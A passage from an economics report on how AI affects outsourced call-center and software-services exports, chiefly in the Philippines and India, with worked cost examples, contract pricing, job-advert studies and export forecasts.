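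Translation also favors large centers because it lets them pool agents across languages. A center needs some spare agents in case many customers call at once, and small teams need proportionally more of them. A common rule of thumb is to staff for the average number of calls in progress plus the square root of that number. Suppose a retailer has ten language teams, each with nine calls in progress on average. Each team needs 9 + 3 = 12 agents, or 120 in all. If translation lets any agent take any call, a single team needs 90 + 9.5, or about 100.

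The retailer therefore needs a sixth fewer staff, even with people still answering every call. It also no longer has to hire where people speak its customers' languages, which weakens the case for a French-speaking center in Tunisia. A new country could host the combined team, but a company that already has thousands of agents in Manila has little reason to build a center elsewhere. The Korean chats in the trial went to an existing Philippine center, which fits this pattern. Newcomers have a better chance with smaller clients, or with text chat, which doesn't depend on live speech translation.

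### Calls without a person

Companies often report what share of contacts AI "resolves", but the figures are hard to compare. Some companies count every contact in which the customer did not reach a person, so a customer who gives up counts as a success. Alibaba's measure, whether the customer comes back with the same problem, is much stricter. Human agents often fail by that standard too, so a fair test would apply it to both.

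Few independent tests do this. In the cross-border retail platform's trial, the chatbot sold about as much as human agents did, though the margin of error was wide. At Alibaba, a chatbot responded to every customer first, but the company still had an estimated 38,000 human agents on Taobao in early 2024, based on the share of the workforce in its trial.

Employers have had mixed results with AI in customer service. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had hurt quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for the work again. That year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had linked to a new voice bot, after a union said that calls were increasing. The American software company Salesforce,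 by contrast, cut 4,000 customer service jobs, according to Fortune. The two reversals show the risk of hasty cuts, but they involved older models and are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

AI can handle a large share of calls but save a smaller share of agents' work if the calls it takes are short. Some Philippine firms expect AI to take over up to half of simple tasks and calls within three years. If AI takes half of all calls, and those calls average three minutes while the rest average nine, it saves only a quarter of agents' working time (3 out of 12 minutes). The remaining calls are harder, so fewer applicants will qualify to take them. New recruits also lose the easy calls they used to learn on, whereas the software company's assistant helped them learn.

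AI will not necessarily cost less than offshore agents. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) collects industry guides that put the full cost of an offshore agent at $8.50 to $23 an hour, or about $1.10 to $2.90 a call at eight calls an hour. The consultancy Gartner forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per problem resolved, because data centers are getting more expensive and vendors will stop subsidizing their prices. If so, people could remain cheaper for short calls. For technical support, where an agent resolving two problems an hour costs $4.25 to $11.50 per problem, AI would be much cheaper at $3. The forecast may well be too high, since the price of a given level of AI has fallen quickly so far.

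Some vendors now sell a compromise in which AI does the talking and a person supervises. *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a new product that lets one supervisor watch up to four calls, advise the AI privately or take over. If calls last six minutes and the supervisor earns $15 an hour, labor costs at least 38 cents a call, instead of $1.50 with one person per call. The source is a product description, not a measured result. If two customers need the supervisor at once, one has to wait. Workers in Manila could still supervise the calls, as in Ide and Talamàs's model with basic AI, but each contract would need far fewer of them.

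### How higher productivity affects jobs

If agents become 15 percent more productive, a center needs fewer of them for the same work. But it can also charge less, and clients may then buy more. Suppose a center with 1,000 agents charges $5 a contact, of which $3 pays for agents' time and $2 for everything else. With a free AI assistant, agents' time costs $2.61 ($3 / 1.15). If the center passes on the whole saving, its price falls to $4.61, or by 7.8 percent. The number of jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is how much more clients buy for each 1 percent cut in price:

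| Extra contacts for each 1% cut in price | Total change in contacts | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 870 |
| 0.5% | +3.9% | 904 |
| 2% | +15.7% | 1,006 |
| 3% | +23.5% | 1,074 |

To keep all 1,000 agents, the center needs 15 percent more contacts, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9. If the AI vendor charges for the assistant, the price falls by less and the elasticity has to be higher. For the software company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that handling the same number of problems would take 12 percent fewer hours.

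Total demand for customer service probably responds weakly to price, because customers don't need more help, such as password resets, when agents cost less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest it may respond more to quality, since many customers now avoid calling because of long waits. A single country can also win work from others if its centers adopt AI first. A small exporter has more to gain this way than the Philippines, which already has about 40 percent of the world's outsourced customer service workers.

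The same calculation gives a much worse result for employment when AI takes the calls. If one person supervises four calls at a time, the cost of agents' time falls from $3 to 75 cents a contact and the price falls from $5 to $2.75, a cut of 45 percent. Contacts would have to quadruple to keep everyone employed, which requires an elasticity of almost 7. Demand for customer service could not plausibly rise that much, although a center might find its agents other work.

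Philippine call centers are still adding workers. As the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), they might have hired even more without AI, and American proposals to discourage offshoring could also be deterring clients. In a survey by the Philippine industry's association, which Bjurman Bergman and Wang report, 13 percent of firms said AI had added jobs and 8 percent said it had eliminated jobs. But the survey counts firms rather than jobs, so a firm that hired ten people to supervise AI would count as much as one that let a thousand agents go.

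## Job adverts, contracts and prices in Indian software services

India's largest software contractors are listed on stock exchanges, so unlike most call centers they must publish their revenue and profits. Their contracts are private, but executives discuss prices with journalists and investors. These sources and online job adverts give a fair picture of how AI is changing an industry that has mostly sold programmers' time.

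### Selling code by the hour

For almost thirty years, Indian software services firms had a simple business model. *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*, a newsletter from the broker Zerodha, gives the example of a firm that took work costing $150 an hour in New York, gave it to much cheaper engineers in Bengaluru, kept the difference and grew by hiring more engineers. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for every hour worked. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor quotes one sum for the whole job, usually after estimating the hours. With both types of contract, firms put a few experienced engineers in charge of many recent graduates, an arrangement the industry calls the pyramid.

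Suppose a British bank orders a change to its payment system that takes 1,000 hours, at $30 an hour. The engineers cost the contractor $20 an hour, and its offices, sales staff and managers cost another $4,000, which leaves a profit of $6,000. (The numbers are invented, but Business Today's *How India’s IT sector is facing up to the AI threat* puts the industry's staff costs at a similar level, 60 to 70 percent.) AI tools costing $1,000 then cut the job to 700 hours:

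| | Before AI | AI, paid by the hour | AI, same fixed price | AI, fixed price cut by 25% | AI, saving shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $30,000 | $21,000 | $30,000 | $22,500 | $27,500 |
| Engineers | $20,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| AI tools | – | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Other costs | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| **Profit** | **$6,000** | **$2,000** | **$11,000** | **$3,500** | **$8,500** |

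A contractor paid by the hour loses 30 percent of its revenue and two-thirds of its profit on a job if it finishes in 30 percent fewer hours. It then needs 43 percent more jobs to keep its engineers as busy as before. Under a fixed-price contract, working faster is very profitable, but only until the contract ends, because rivals with the same tools will bid less for the next one. The contractor can cut its price by 17 percent, to $25,000, and still make a profit of $6,000. If the client insists on a 25 percent cut, the contractor has to finish in 575 hours to make as much as before. Any price cut also reduces the value of India's exports unless clients order more work.

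### Job adverts before ChatGPT

Indian service firms that took up AI were already advertising fewer non-AI jobs in the 2010s. *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023) studied about 15.5 million service-sector adverts posted from 2010 to 2019 on India's largest jobs website, which carries around 60 percent of the country's online vacancies. The study had no direct data on which firms used AI, so it relied on adverts that listed skills such as machine learning. The share of such adverts rose from 0.37 percent in 2015 to 1.03 percent in 2019.

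A growing bank may hire AI specialists and other staff at the same time, so comparing firms with and without AI adverts would be misleading. The researchers instead used the jobs that each firm had advertised in each city at the start of the period. They scored occupations by how far their tasks overlapped with what patented AI was designed to do. For example, an office that had mostly sought actuaries or civil engineers got a high score. High-scoring offices later advertised for more AI skills. The researchers then estimated how other adverts changed between 2010–2012 and 2017–2019, using only the AI hiring that the early scores predicted and allowing for region, industry and firm size.

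Where AI adverts grew 1 percent faster, other adverts grew 3.61 percentage points less and the median wage on offer grew 2.6 points less. Total adverts, including those for AI jobs, grew 3.57 points less, so the new AI jobs made up for almost none of the loss. The decline was steepest for managers and professionals, including engineers, and for analytical rather than routine work. Much of the fall in wage offers came from this change in the mix of jobs. With the mix held constant, only the top 1 percent of wage offers were clearly lower.

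The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because a firm can buy AI software without advertising for a specialist. If the high-scoring offices also did that, the method attributes the whole fall in vacancies to a few AI adverts and overstates the harm from each one. Later slides by Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2024) instead measure AI hiring by the predicted probability that an office adopts AI at all. They report that a 1 percent rise in this probability lowers growth in other vacancies by 8.1 points and in median wage offers by 4 points. These estimates use a different scale from the earlier ones, so the larger numbers do not mean that the effect grew. The results also held with another exposure score and with a later starting period.

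The study has two serious limits as evidence on software exports. Its main estimates exclude the IT industry, because the researchers wanted to study firms that use AI rather than firms that build it. The estimates therefore describe Indian banks and consultancies better than the contractors in Bengaluru. The data also end three years before ChatGPT, and the 2024 slides carry the label "pre-GenAI". At the district level, the researchers found no significant effect on hiring, possibly because other firms, including IT firms, hired the people that firms using AI did not.

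Newer data on Indian job adverts are more limited. According to Governance Now's *AI@Work*, AI-related jobs rose from 2.9 percent of vacancies in South Asia in January 2023 to 6.5 percent in March 2025. A share can't show whether AI jobs added to other hiring or replaced it.

### Fewer junior programmers

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* offers much better evidence for the years after ChatGPT, though mostly from the clients' side. It follows 5,414 multinationals from 2021 to mid-2025. Many of them bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, after it launched for companies in January 2023. All of them already kept their code on GitHub, under contracts whose review dates were set before Copilot existed. Large companies find it easiest to buy a new tool at these reviews because their lawyers and security staff are already meeting. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt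 Copilot sooner, for reasons that had little to do with their hiring plans.

A year after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. If Copilot explains the whole difference, firms that bought it because of the review cut their quarterly hiring by 29 percent. The margin of error on that figure is very wide, from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers did not clearly change. No more people than usual left their jobs. One of the two researchers works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

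Among the 4,509 firms with staff in India, the researchers found no sign that Copilot had made offshore engineers more attractive to employers. After a review, technical hiring fell by about 6 percent in India and 3 percent in the home country, but the Indian estimate is compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to a 36 percent rise. It also covers only the multinationals' own employees, such as those in global capability centers, so it would not show whether a firm that stopped hiring graduates in Pune had given the work to a contractor or to no one.

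The contractors' headcount has almost stopped growing. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* cites a press report that India's top IT firms added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the fiscal year to March 2026. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them, cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025, so if the count includes TCS, the other firms were still hiring. TCS still employed 598,056 people at the end of September 2026, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026).

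AI is only part of the reason for the contractors' slowdown. It began about four years ago, around the time ChatGPT appeared, when interest rates were rising and clients were cutting their budgets. Technical hiring at the multinationals fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024, and the Copilot study attributes between a tenth and a half of that fall to the assistant, depending on how widely the study's estimates apply. But the jobs Copilot affected most, junior ones consisting mainly of coding, are also at the bottom of the Indian contractors' staffing pyramid.

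### Price cuts and new contract terms

Clients know that coding has become faster, and they want to pay less for it. The head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian contractor, told Reuters that clients were demanding the same work faster and for 25 to 30 percent less. Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh (2026) also report in *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts* that contracts are getting shorter and that some clients use AI to take work back in-house. Some clients renegotiate before their contracts expire because, as Dhruvaraj (2026) explains in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, AI changes the labor a job needs much faster than multiyear contracts come up for renewal. The rating agency Crisil likewise says that AI is triggering renegotiations and making clients slower to go ahead with projects, according to IANS's *India’s IT services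 sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026).

Contractors are responding by charging for results instead of hours. *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* (Malik, 2026) also describes this trend. Ishwarbharath and colleagues give two examples, citing people familiar with the deals. Cognizant, an American company with much of its workforce in India, agreed with Daimler Truck to split the savings from AI, as in the last column of the table. HCLTech agreed to manage cloud computing for the German utility E.ON without pay for the first year; after that, its fee depends on efficiency gains and other results. At TCS, about 80 percent of contracts in finance, human resources and similar office services now depend on measured outcomes, roughly double the share in late 2023. That figure excludes programming, where it is harder to agree on what counts as a result.

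Payment by results lets a contractor profit from working faster, but it moves the risk to the contractor. Tech Mahindra's chief executive said some rivals were pricing in productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years. If they don't achieve those gains, they will have to do the work at a loss. Infosys, the second-largest Indian contractor, says it has walked away from deals that no longer made economic sense. A large company can also wait a year to be paid, as HCLTech agreed to do, while a new software firm in Dhaka or Nairobi probably can't.

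Smaller firms are otherwise doing well. A huge workforce matters less than it used to in winning large deals. In the quarter from April to June 2026, revenue grew by 16 percent at Persistent and by about a third at Coforge, another mid-sized firm, compared with 1 to 3 percent at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Some of the larger firms' slow growth therefore reflects work that moved to other Indian firms, which does not reduce India's exports.

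The Japanese bank Nomura expects price cuts linked to AI to take 3 to 4 percent off the revenue of Indian IT firms in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). This is a forecast, and nobody can observe what the firms would have earned without AI. Nomura also says clients now save 25 to 40 percent, up from the 15 to 25 percent discounts they used to get at renewal.

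The two estimates are compatible if only some contracts change price each year. With an extra discount of 10 to 15 points, total revenue falls by 2.5 to 3.8 percent in a year if a quarter of it comes up for renewal. At that pace, the cuts would reach every contract in four years, leaving revenue for the same work 10 to 15 percent lower. Early renegotiation would make this loss happen sooner without increasing it.

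Nomura thinks the drag could start to ease within two or three quarters, since much of the business has already been through one round of cuts. That looks optimistic, because it depends on clients not asking for a second round as the tools improve. By contrast, analysts at the Indian broker Systematix expect more pressure on prices in the near to medium term, as reported in webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026).

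Dollar figures are a better guide to exports than rupee figures, because a falling rupee can hide some of the damage. Crisil expects the rupee to lose 5 to 7 percent of its value this fiscal year, so a contractor with flat dollar sales would report growth in rupees.

### Coding agents and large programs

The coding assistants in the Copilot study mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. The agents that now carry out whole software projects compete more directly with contractors. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* raises the possibility that these agents will replace more of junior engineers' work, or some of senior engineers' work.

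Moving a program to a newer language is a classic outsourcing job, because it takes many hours and the old program already shows what the new one should do. In a hypothetical example, the job takes eight people 18 months, or about 23,000 hours. If an engineer costs $100 an hour in America and $30 in Bengaluru, sending the work to India saves $1.6 million. If one engineer with AI agents could finish it in three months, or 480 hours, sending the work to India would save only $34,000. Even if testing and review raised the total to 2,400 hours, the saving would be less than $200,000. That may be too little for a company to bother explaining its software to a contractor on another continent.

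The saving in hours would be smaller for old systems that nobody fully understands. A contractor who takes over a bank's 30-year-old system first has to find out what it does and which of its oddities the bank relies on. The new code then has to pass security checks and run alongside the old system for months. AI speeds up some of this work, but much less than it speeds up writing code.

Lower costs could also create demand. Few companies would spend $2 million to rewrite a program that still works, but many might do it for $200,000. If ten times as many did, contractors as a group would earn as much as before. But they would need far fewer hours per project, and would have to compete for those projects with clients' own engineers using the same agents.

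### Revenue from deploying AI

Contractors also sell a newer service, setting up AI inside other companies. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle loan applications must connect it to old databases, clean up the data, decide what the agent may do and test it. Systematix expects this need to support demand for Indian firms, according to webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026). Infosys estimates that the market for AI services could reach $300 billion to $400 billion by 2030, as Scroll reports. The estimate comes from a seller and covers what all suppliers could compete for, so it is a poor guide to what India will earn.

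Actual revenue is better evidence. The table uses figures for the quarter to September 2026 from EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). The last two rows convert each company's AI figure to the other's basis.

| | TCS | Infosys |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $7.64 billion | $5.15 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 2.4% | 1.3% |
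| AI revenue, as reported | $3.1 billion a year at the current rate | 10.5% of the quarter's revenue |
| As a share of revenue | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| As a yearly rate | $3.1 billion | $2.2 billion |

The two companies look alike after the conversion, but they report on different bases and may not count the same projects as AI. Contractors also have a strong incentive to apply the label broadly, because investors reward it. If a programmer who maintains a website starts using an AI agent, the same contract could be reclassified as AI work without the client spending any more.

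Infosys's work outside AI appears to be shrinking. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that AI brought in 8.2 percent of the company's revenue in the June quarter, and total revenue grew by 1.2 percent the following quarter (EconoTimes, *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth*, 2026). For every $100 of revenue in the June quarter, $8.20 came from AI and $91.80 from other work. In the September quarter, the total was $101.20, with about $10.60 from AI and $90.60 from other work. The other work therefore shrank by 1.3 percent in three months, unless Infosys had moved some of it into the AI category.

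New AI work can plausibly make up for the price cuts. If the cuts reduce revenue by 3 to 4 percent a year and AI projects bring in a tenth of revenue, AI revenue has to grow by 30 to 40 percent a year to offset the loss. Infosys's AI revenue grew by 29 percent in a single quarter. TCS's chief executive says that new work has so far offset the losses, which is consistent with the large contractors' slow but positive growth. Nomura expects AI's share of the industry's revenue to reach 15 to 20 percent by March 2028. It also expects some multinationals to sell their global capability centers to contractors. These sales would raise the contractors' revenue but not India's exports, because the export statistics already include the centers' work.

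The revenue is easier to replace than the jobs. TCS is adding engineers who work closely with clients to speed up their use of AI. These engineers need to understand a client's business as well as its software, and new graduates of Indian engineering colleges rarely do. Contractors used to train graduates by giving them simple code to write, but V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, told Reuters that "we no longer need basic coding".

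## National export figures and cross-country forecasts

India's exports of software services are growing more than three times as fast as the sales of its largest contractors. Philippine call centers and back offices are still adding jobs, though the industry's association has given up its target for 2028. National totals include the many offices and small firms that platform data and company accounts leave out, but they also reflect other influences from the same years, such as falling currencies and American politics.

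### India's exports and India's contractors

Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) compares the Indian central bank's export figures with the sales of the ten largest listed IT firms. The ten include giants such as TCS and Infosys, and the fast-growing Persistent and Coforge.

| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 | Growth in dollars | Growth in rupees |
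|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software services exports | $180.6 billion | $203.7 billion | 12.8% | about 18% |
| Sales of the ten largest firms | $90.1 billion | $93.3 billion | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Sales as a share of exports | 49.9% | 45.8% | | |

A broader count by Nasscom, the Indian industry association, also shows growth, with technology exports rising by 13 percent to $264.4 billion, so the increase is not just a result of the central bank's method.

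The rupee columns show faster growth because the rupee lost about 4 percent of its value against the dollar. The weaker rupee may also have caused some of the growth by increasing demand. If an engineer in Bengaluru earns the same salary in rupees, she costs an American client about 4 percent less in dollars, and the client may hire more engineers.

The most common explanation for the gap is the growth of global capability centers. When a British bank moves work from a contractor in Bengaluru to its own office in Pune, the contractor loses the revenue, but the work still counts as an Indian export. G Chokkalingam, who runs an Indian investment research firm, told Business Standard that the centers had grown fast and taken market share from contractors. The explanation is plausible, but the article presents it only as a possibility and gives no figure for the centers' exports.

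Subtracting the ten firms' sales from the total does not give that figure either, because their sales include work that their American and European subsidiaries do locally, which is not an Indian export. The Indian parent companies alone earned $67.3 billion in foreign currency, or 33 percent of software exports. The remaining two-thirds or so includes exports by the capability centers, but also by thousands of smaller software firms and the Indian offices of foreign contractors such as Accenture and Cognizant.

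AI did not start this shift. The ten firms' sales peaked at 71.9 percent of exports in the year to March 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and had fallen to about 65 percent by the year to March 2021. AI may be speeding up the decline, because a bank that needs 70 engineers instead of 100 can more easily hire them itself.

The shift changes who earns the money. In the invented contract, a contractor charged a British bank $30,000, of which $20,000 paid for engineers, $4,000 covered other costs and $6,000 was profit. If the bank instead hires the same engineers for its own office in Pune, the office will typically bill the bank for its costs plus a markup. With a markup of 15 percent, the bill is $27,600. India's exports from this work fall by 8 percent, while the contractor loses $30,000 in revenue. The engineers earn as much as before. The contractor's shareholders lose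 their $6,000 profit, and the $3,600 markup belongs to the bank, which pays Indian tax on it.

This kind of export growth therefore benefits experienced engineers and the Indian treasury more than Indian business owners, and it may do little for new graduates. The export figures don't include headcount, so they can't show whether capability centers are hiring the people contractors no longer need. The multinationals that bought coding assistants cut their junior hiring, which makes this seem less likely.

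### The Philippine forecast

Nearly three-quarters of the clients of Philippine contact centers are in the United States, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. In 2022 the industry's association, known as IBPAP, set a target of 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026 it replaced the target with a range, as Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, reports. The last column divides revenue by workers:

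| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
| 2028, original target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, faster growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, slower growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

The 2025 revenue is derived from Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026), which reports that revenue in the faster scenario would be $10.2 billion higher than in 2025.

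Revenue per worker in 2028 is almost the same in all three forecasts, so IBPAP has lowered its expectations for the size of the industry but not for each worker. Jack Madrid, its chief executive at the time, described the new plan as a "shift from capacity to capability", in which growth comes from the value that each worker creates, but there is no such shift in the forecasts. The plan has revenue per worker growing by only a little over 3 percent a year, and dollar inflation will offset much of that.

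Revenue per worker also differs from pay because it has to cover rent, software and the owners' profit, and most of the contact center firms are foreign-owned. If a center starts paying an American vendor $1,000 a year per agent for AI tools and passes the cost on to clients, revenue per worker rises by $1,000 without making anyone in Manila better off.

In the slower scenario, revenue grows by 7 percent over three years while the industry loses 40,000 jobs. Although that loss would be small for an industry of this size, it would be a large change for young Filipinos, who have been able to count on new jobs there every year.

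### Growth rates that disagree

Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, puts the industry's job growth in 2025 at 4.4 percent, while Punongbayan, in The Straits Times, uses 3.7 percent. Most of the difference is probably rounding. The industry had about 1.82 million workers in October 2024. Growth to 1.90 million, the figure Ammachchi uses, is 4.4 percent, and growth to 1.89 million, roughly 10,000 fewer workers, is 3.8 percent.

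According to *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026), a separate association for contact centers and back offices reports that employment grew 4 percent (3.7 percent before rounding), from 1.62 to 1.68 million workers. This part of the industry employs 89 percent of the workers, so its growth can't differ much from that of the industry as a whole.

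All the versions show a slowdown. Ammachchi reports that employment grew by 8.2 percent in 2023 and that IBPAP forecasts 3.6 percent for 2026. The contact center association expects only 2.8 percent. If IBPAP is right about 2026, employment will have to grow by about 4.5 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 to reach even the 2.14 million in the faster scenario.

The original target now looks unrealistic because meeting it would require growth of 9.6 percent a year from 2025. Punongbayan therefore sees the cut partly as a correction of ambitious expectations and not as proof of a shock from AI. That seems right, although the industry grew 8.2 percent in 2023, not far short of the required pace, and something slowed it down after that.

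### Fewer job adverts, more workers

Online job adverts are much less encouraging than the headcount. Bjurman Bergman and Wang report that by 2024, adverts for both call center and IT jobs in the Philippines had fallen to less than half their level in the last quarter of 2022. There were more adverts for shop assistants, who serve local customers, than in 2022.

Job adverts can halve while employment keeps growing, because call centers hire mostly to replace people who leave. If a center with 1,000 agents loses 30 percent of them in a year, it has to hire 380 people to grow by 8 percent. If 15 percent of its 1,080 agents leave the next year and it grows by 4 percent, it hires about 205. The center is still growing, but someone looking for a first job has little more than half the chance of getting one there.

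The leaving rates are invented, and nobody has shown that this happened. The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the whole fall. Adverts for IT jobs dropped sharply after the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced many workers with it. American technology firms were cutting their budgets at the same time, which could have reduced adverts for IT jobs without affecting those for shop assistants in Cebu.

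Headcounts may include people with no work. Philippine law lets an employer put workers on "floating status", without work, for up to six months. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American outsourcing firm TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call center employees. Former employees said in a complaint that TTEC's client Verizon had ended its contract. Such cases would have to be far more common to change the totals, since 1,500 people are less than 0.1 percent of the workforce. But because of floating status, a lost contract may take months to appear in the employment figures.

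The Philippines exports computer services as well as call-center services. The World Bank's *AI, Trade, and Industrial Policy in East Asia and Pacific* (2026) describes computer services exports as booming there and in Malaysia. These segments still provide relatively few jobs. Software and IT services employed nearly 180,000 Filipinos in 2024, many of whom maintained applications or designed screens, tasks that AI agents can increasingly do.

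### Kenya's million jobs

Countries entering the market now face a harder version of the Philippine problem. Kenya's government hopes for a million outsourcing jobs within five years. At the Philippine level of revenue per worker, those jobs would require about $21 billion in annual sales. In 2023, all of Africa earned about $38 billion from digitally delivered services, including banking and telecommunications, compared with $29.4 billion for the Philippines alone. The African estimate is based on Bjurman Bergman and Wang's figure of 0.9 percent of the world total.

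Kenya could create the jobs with lower sales if its workers charged less. Even at half the Philippine revenue per worker, though, it would need sales of more than $10 billion a year. It would also have to win this business while the market leader expects to add at most 250,000 jobs in three years.

Export prospects also depend on the type of work. Bjurman Bergman and Wang list Kenya and the Philippines as the main suppliers of outsourced data entry, a simple task that software can often do. Kenya also sells data labeling, which involves marking up pictures and text to train AI. AI creates demand for this work but can also do some of it.

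Forecasts for Africa remain optimistic. Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite one from 2024 in which the continent's outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.2 million people, adds up to 1.5 million more jobs in five years. To add 1.5 million, employment would have to grow almost 18 percent a year. Ghana, Morocco and South Africa have grown strongly in recent years from a low base, so rapid growth is possible for individual countries. But forecasters made similar mistakes about the Philippines in 2022, when they assumed that a boom would continue.

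### Why totals cannot isolate AI

Measuring AI's effect on Philippine employment requires an estimate of what employment would have been without AI, and a national total does not provide one. Growth of 4 percent could mean that AI had no effect, that it prevented growth of 8 percent, or that it kept the industry from shrinking.

Revenue and headcount together don't solve the problem. Here are two invented call center industries in the same year:

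| | Little effect of AI | Large effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price per contact | +2% | −10% |
| Contacts handled | +2.9% | +16.7% |
| Contacts per worker | no change | +13.3% |
| **Revenue** | **+5%** | **+5%** |
| **Workers** | **+2.9%** | **+2.9%** |

In the second industry, AI makes each worker 13 percent more productive, competition passes the saving on to clients, and clients respond by buying much more. The published totals are the same for both industries. Telling them apart would require data on prices and the number of contacts, and those data are usually private.

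The totals also hide losses at some firms behind gains at others. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence of negative effects in call centers and outsourcing in India and the Philippines. Employment can still grow overall, because one center can lose a contract to a chatbot while another opens a new site.

Weak demand after the pandemic boom could also explain the slowdown. Growth would probably have fallen from its 2023 rate even without AI.

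American politics could also slow export growth. Punongbayan cites the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, to bring call centers home. As introduced in the Senate in 2025, the bill would deny new federal grants and loans to companies that move call centers abroad and would let callers ask for an agent in the United States. Punongbayan thinks the prospect of restrictions could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. Export totals don't show whether a client postponed a new site in Manila for this reason or because it bought a chatbot.

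The two causes may also reinforce each other. In the invented bookkeeping example, a ban on hiring in Dakar would leave the furniture shop to choose between a local bookkeeper at $60 and software checked in Texas at $25. Rules against offshoring could therefore lead companies to automate calls that people in Manila now answer, without creating many jobs in Ohio.

### Exposure in 135 countries

Economists can infer little about causes from export totals, so they have also tried to predict AI's effects from the kinds of jobs people do. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a study from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, covers 135 countries with two-thirds of the world's employment.

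The researchers start from an index that scores nearly 30,000 work tasks by how far generative AI could automate them. The scores combine a survey of 1,640 Polish workers with the judgment of experts and AI models. For each occupation, they look at the average score and how much scores vary between tasks. Nearly all of a data entry clerk's tasks score high, so AI could replace most of the job. An office manager's tasks range from high to low, so AI is more likely to help with the job than replace it. The researchers then count how many people in each country work in each occupation.

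About 32 percent of workers in high-income countries have jobs exposed to AI, compared with about 15 percent in low-income ones. Most of the difference comes from jobs at risk of automation, which make up less than 3 percent of employment in low-income countries. Jobs that AI could assist are spread more evenly across income groups.

Gmyrek and colleagues next used data on 49 countries to examine who has internet access. Workers at risk of automation usually have it, even in poor countries. In low-income countries, 13 percent of university graduates have jobs at high risk of automation, and 72 percent of that group are online. Many workers whom AI could assist lack access. Only 4.3 percent of shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau have it, compared with almost all in Poland. The researchers conclude that developing countries may experience the disruption before the productivity gains.

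Across the 49 countries, people without internet access hold 67 million of the 442 million jobs that AI could assist, or 15 percent. The gap is severe in places such as Guinea-Bissau and Mali but small in most middle-income countries, including those that export the most services.

The finding does not apply directly to service exports. Anyone who already sells services over the internet is online, and the jobs that AI could assist include those of many shop assistants and taxi drivers, who serve local customers. An agent in Manila can lose her job once her client has access to AI, whatever her own internet connection. Internet access matters more for people who have not yet started exporting. A bookkeeper in Bamako without a connection can't use a translation tool to find her first foreign client, while a client who might have hired her can already use AI.

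The internet data are also rough. The surveys mostly ask about access at home or in daily life rather than at work. For 18 of the countries, the researchers had to predict each person's access from details such as age, education and occupation, using a model that was right 83 percent of the time where they could check it.

Gmyrek and colleagues add that ordinary exposure scores exaggerate AI's effect in poorer countries, because people with the same job title do different work in different countries. Surveys in 46 countries show that workers in developing countries do less analysis and more manual work than those in rich countries, even in highly exposed occupations. An accountant in a small Ghanaian town may spend much of the day on paper receipts.

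This correction may not apply to exporters. The surveys cover workers in general, and those from developing countries mostly date from 2012 to 2016. An accountant in Manila who keeps a Chicago company's books does much the same work as an accountant in Chicago, with the same software. Scores that are too high for a country as a whole could therefore be about right for its export industry.

The researchers worry more about jobs that don't exist yet. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many people, especially women, a route into secure employment. If AI takes over such work before poorer countries have much of it, that route may close before many people there can use it. The researchers compare this to premature deindustrialization, in which countries lose factory jobs before becoming rich. The stakes are similar for service exporters, since women hold about 54 percent of Philippine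 outsourcing jobs.

### Four groups of exporters

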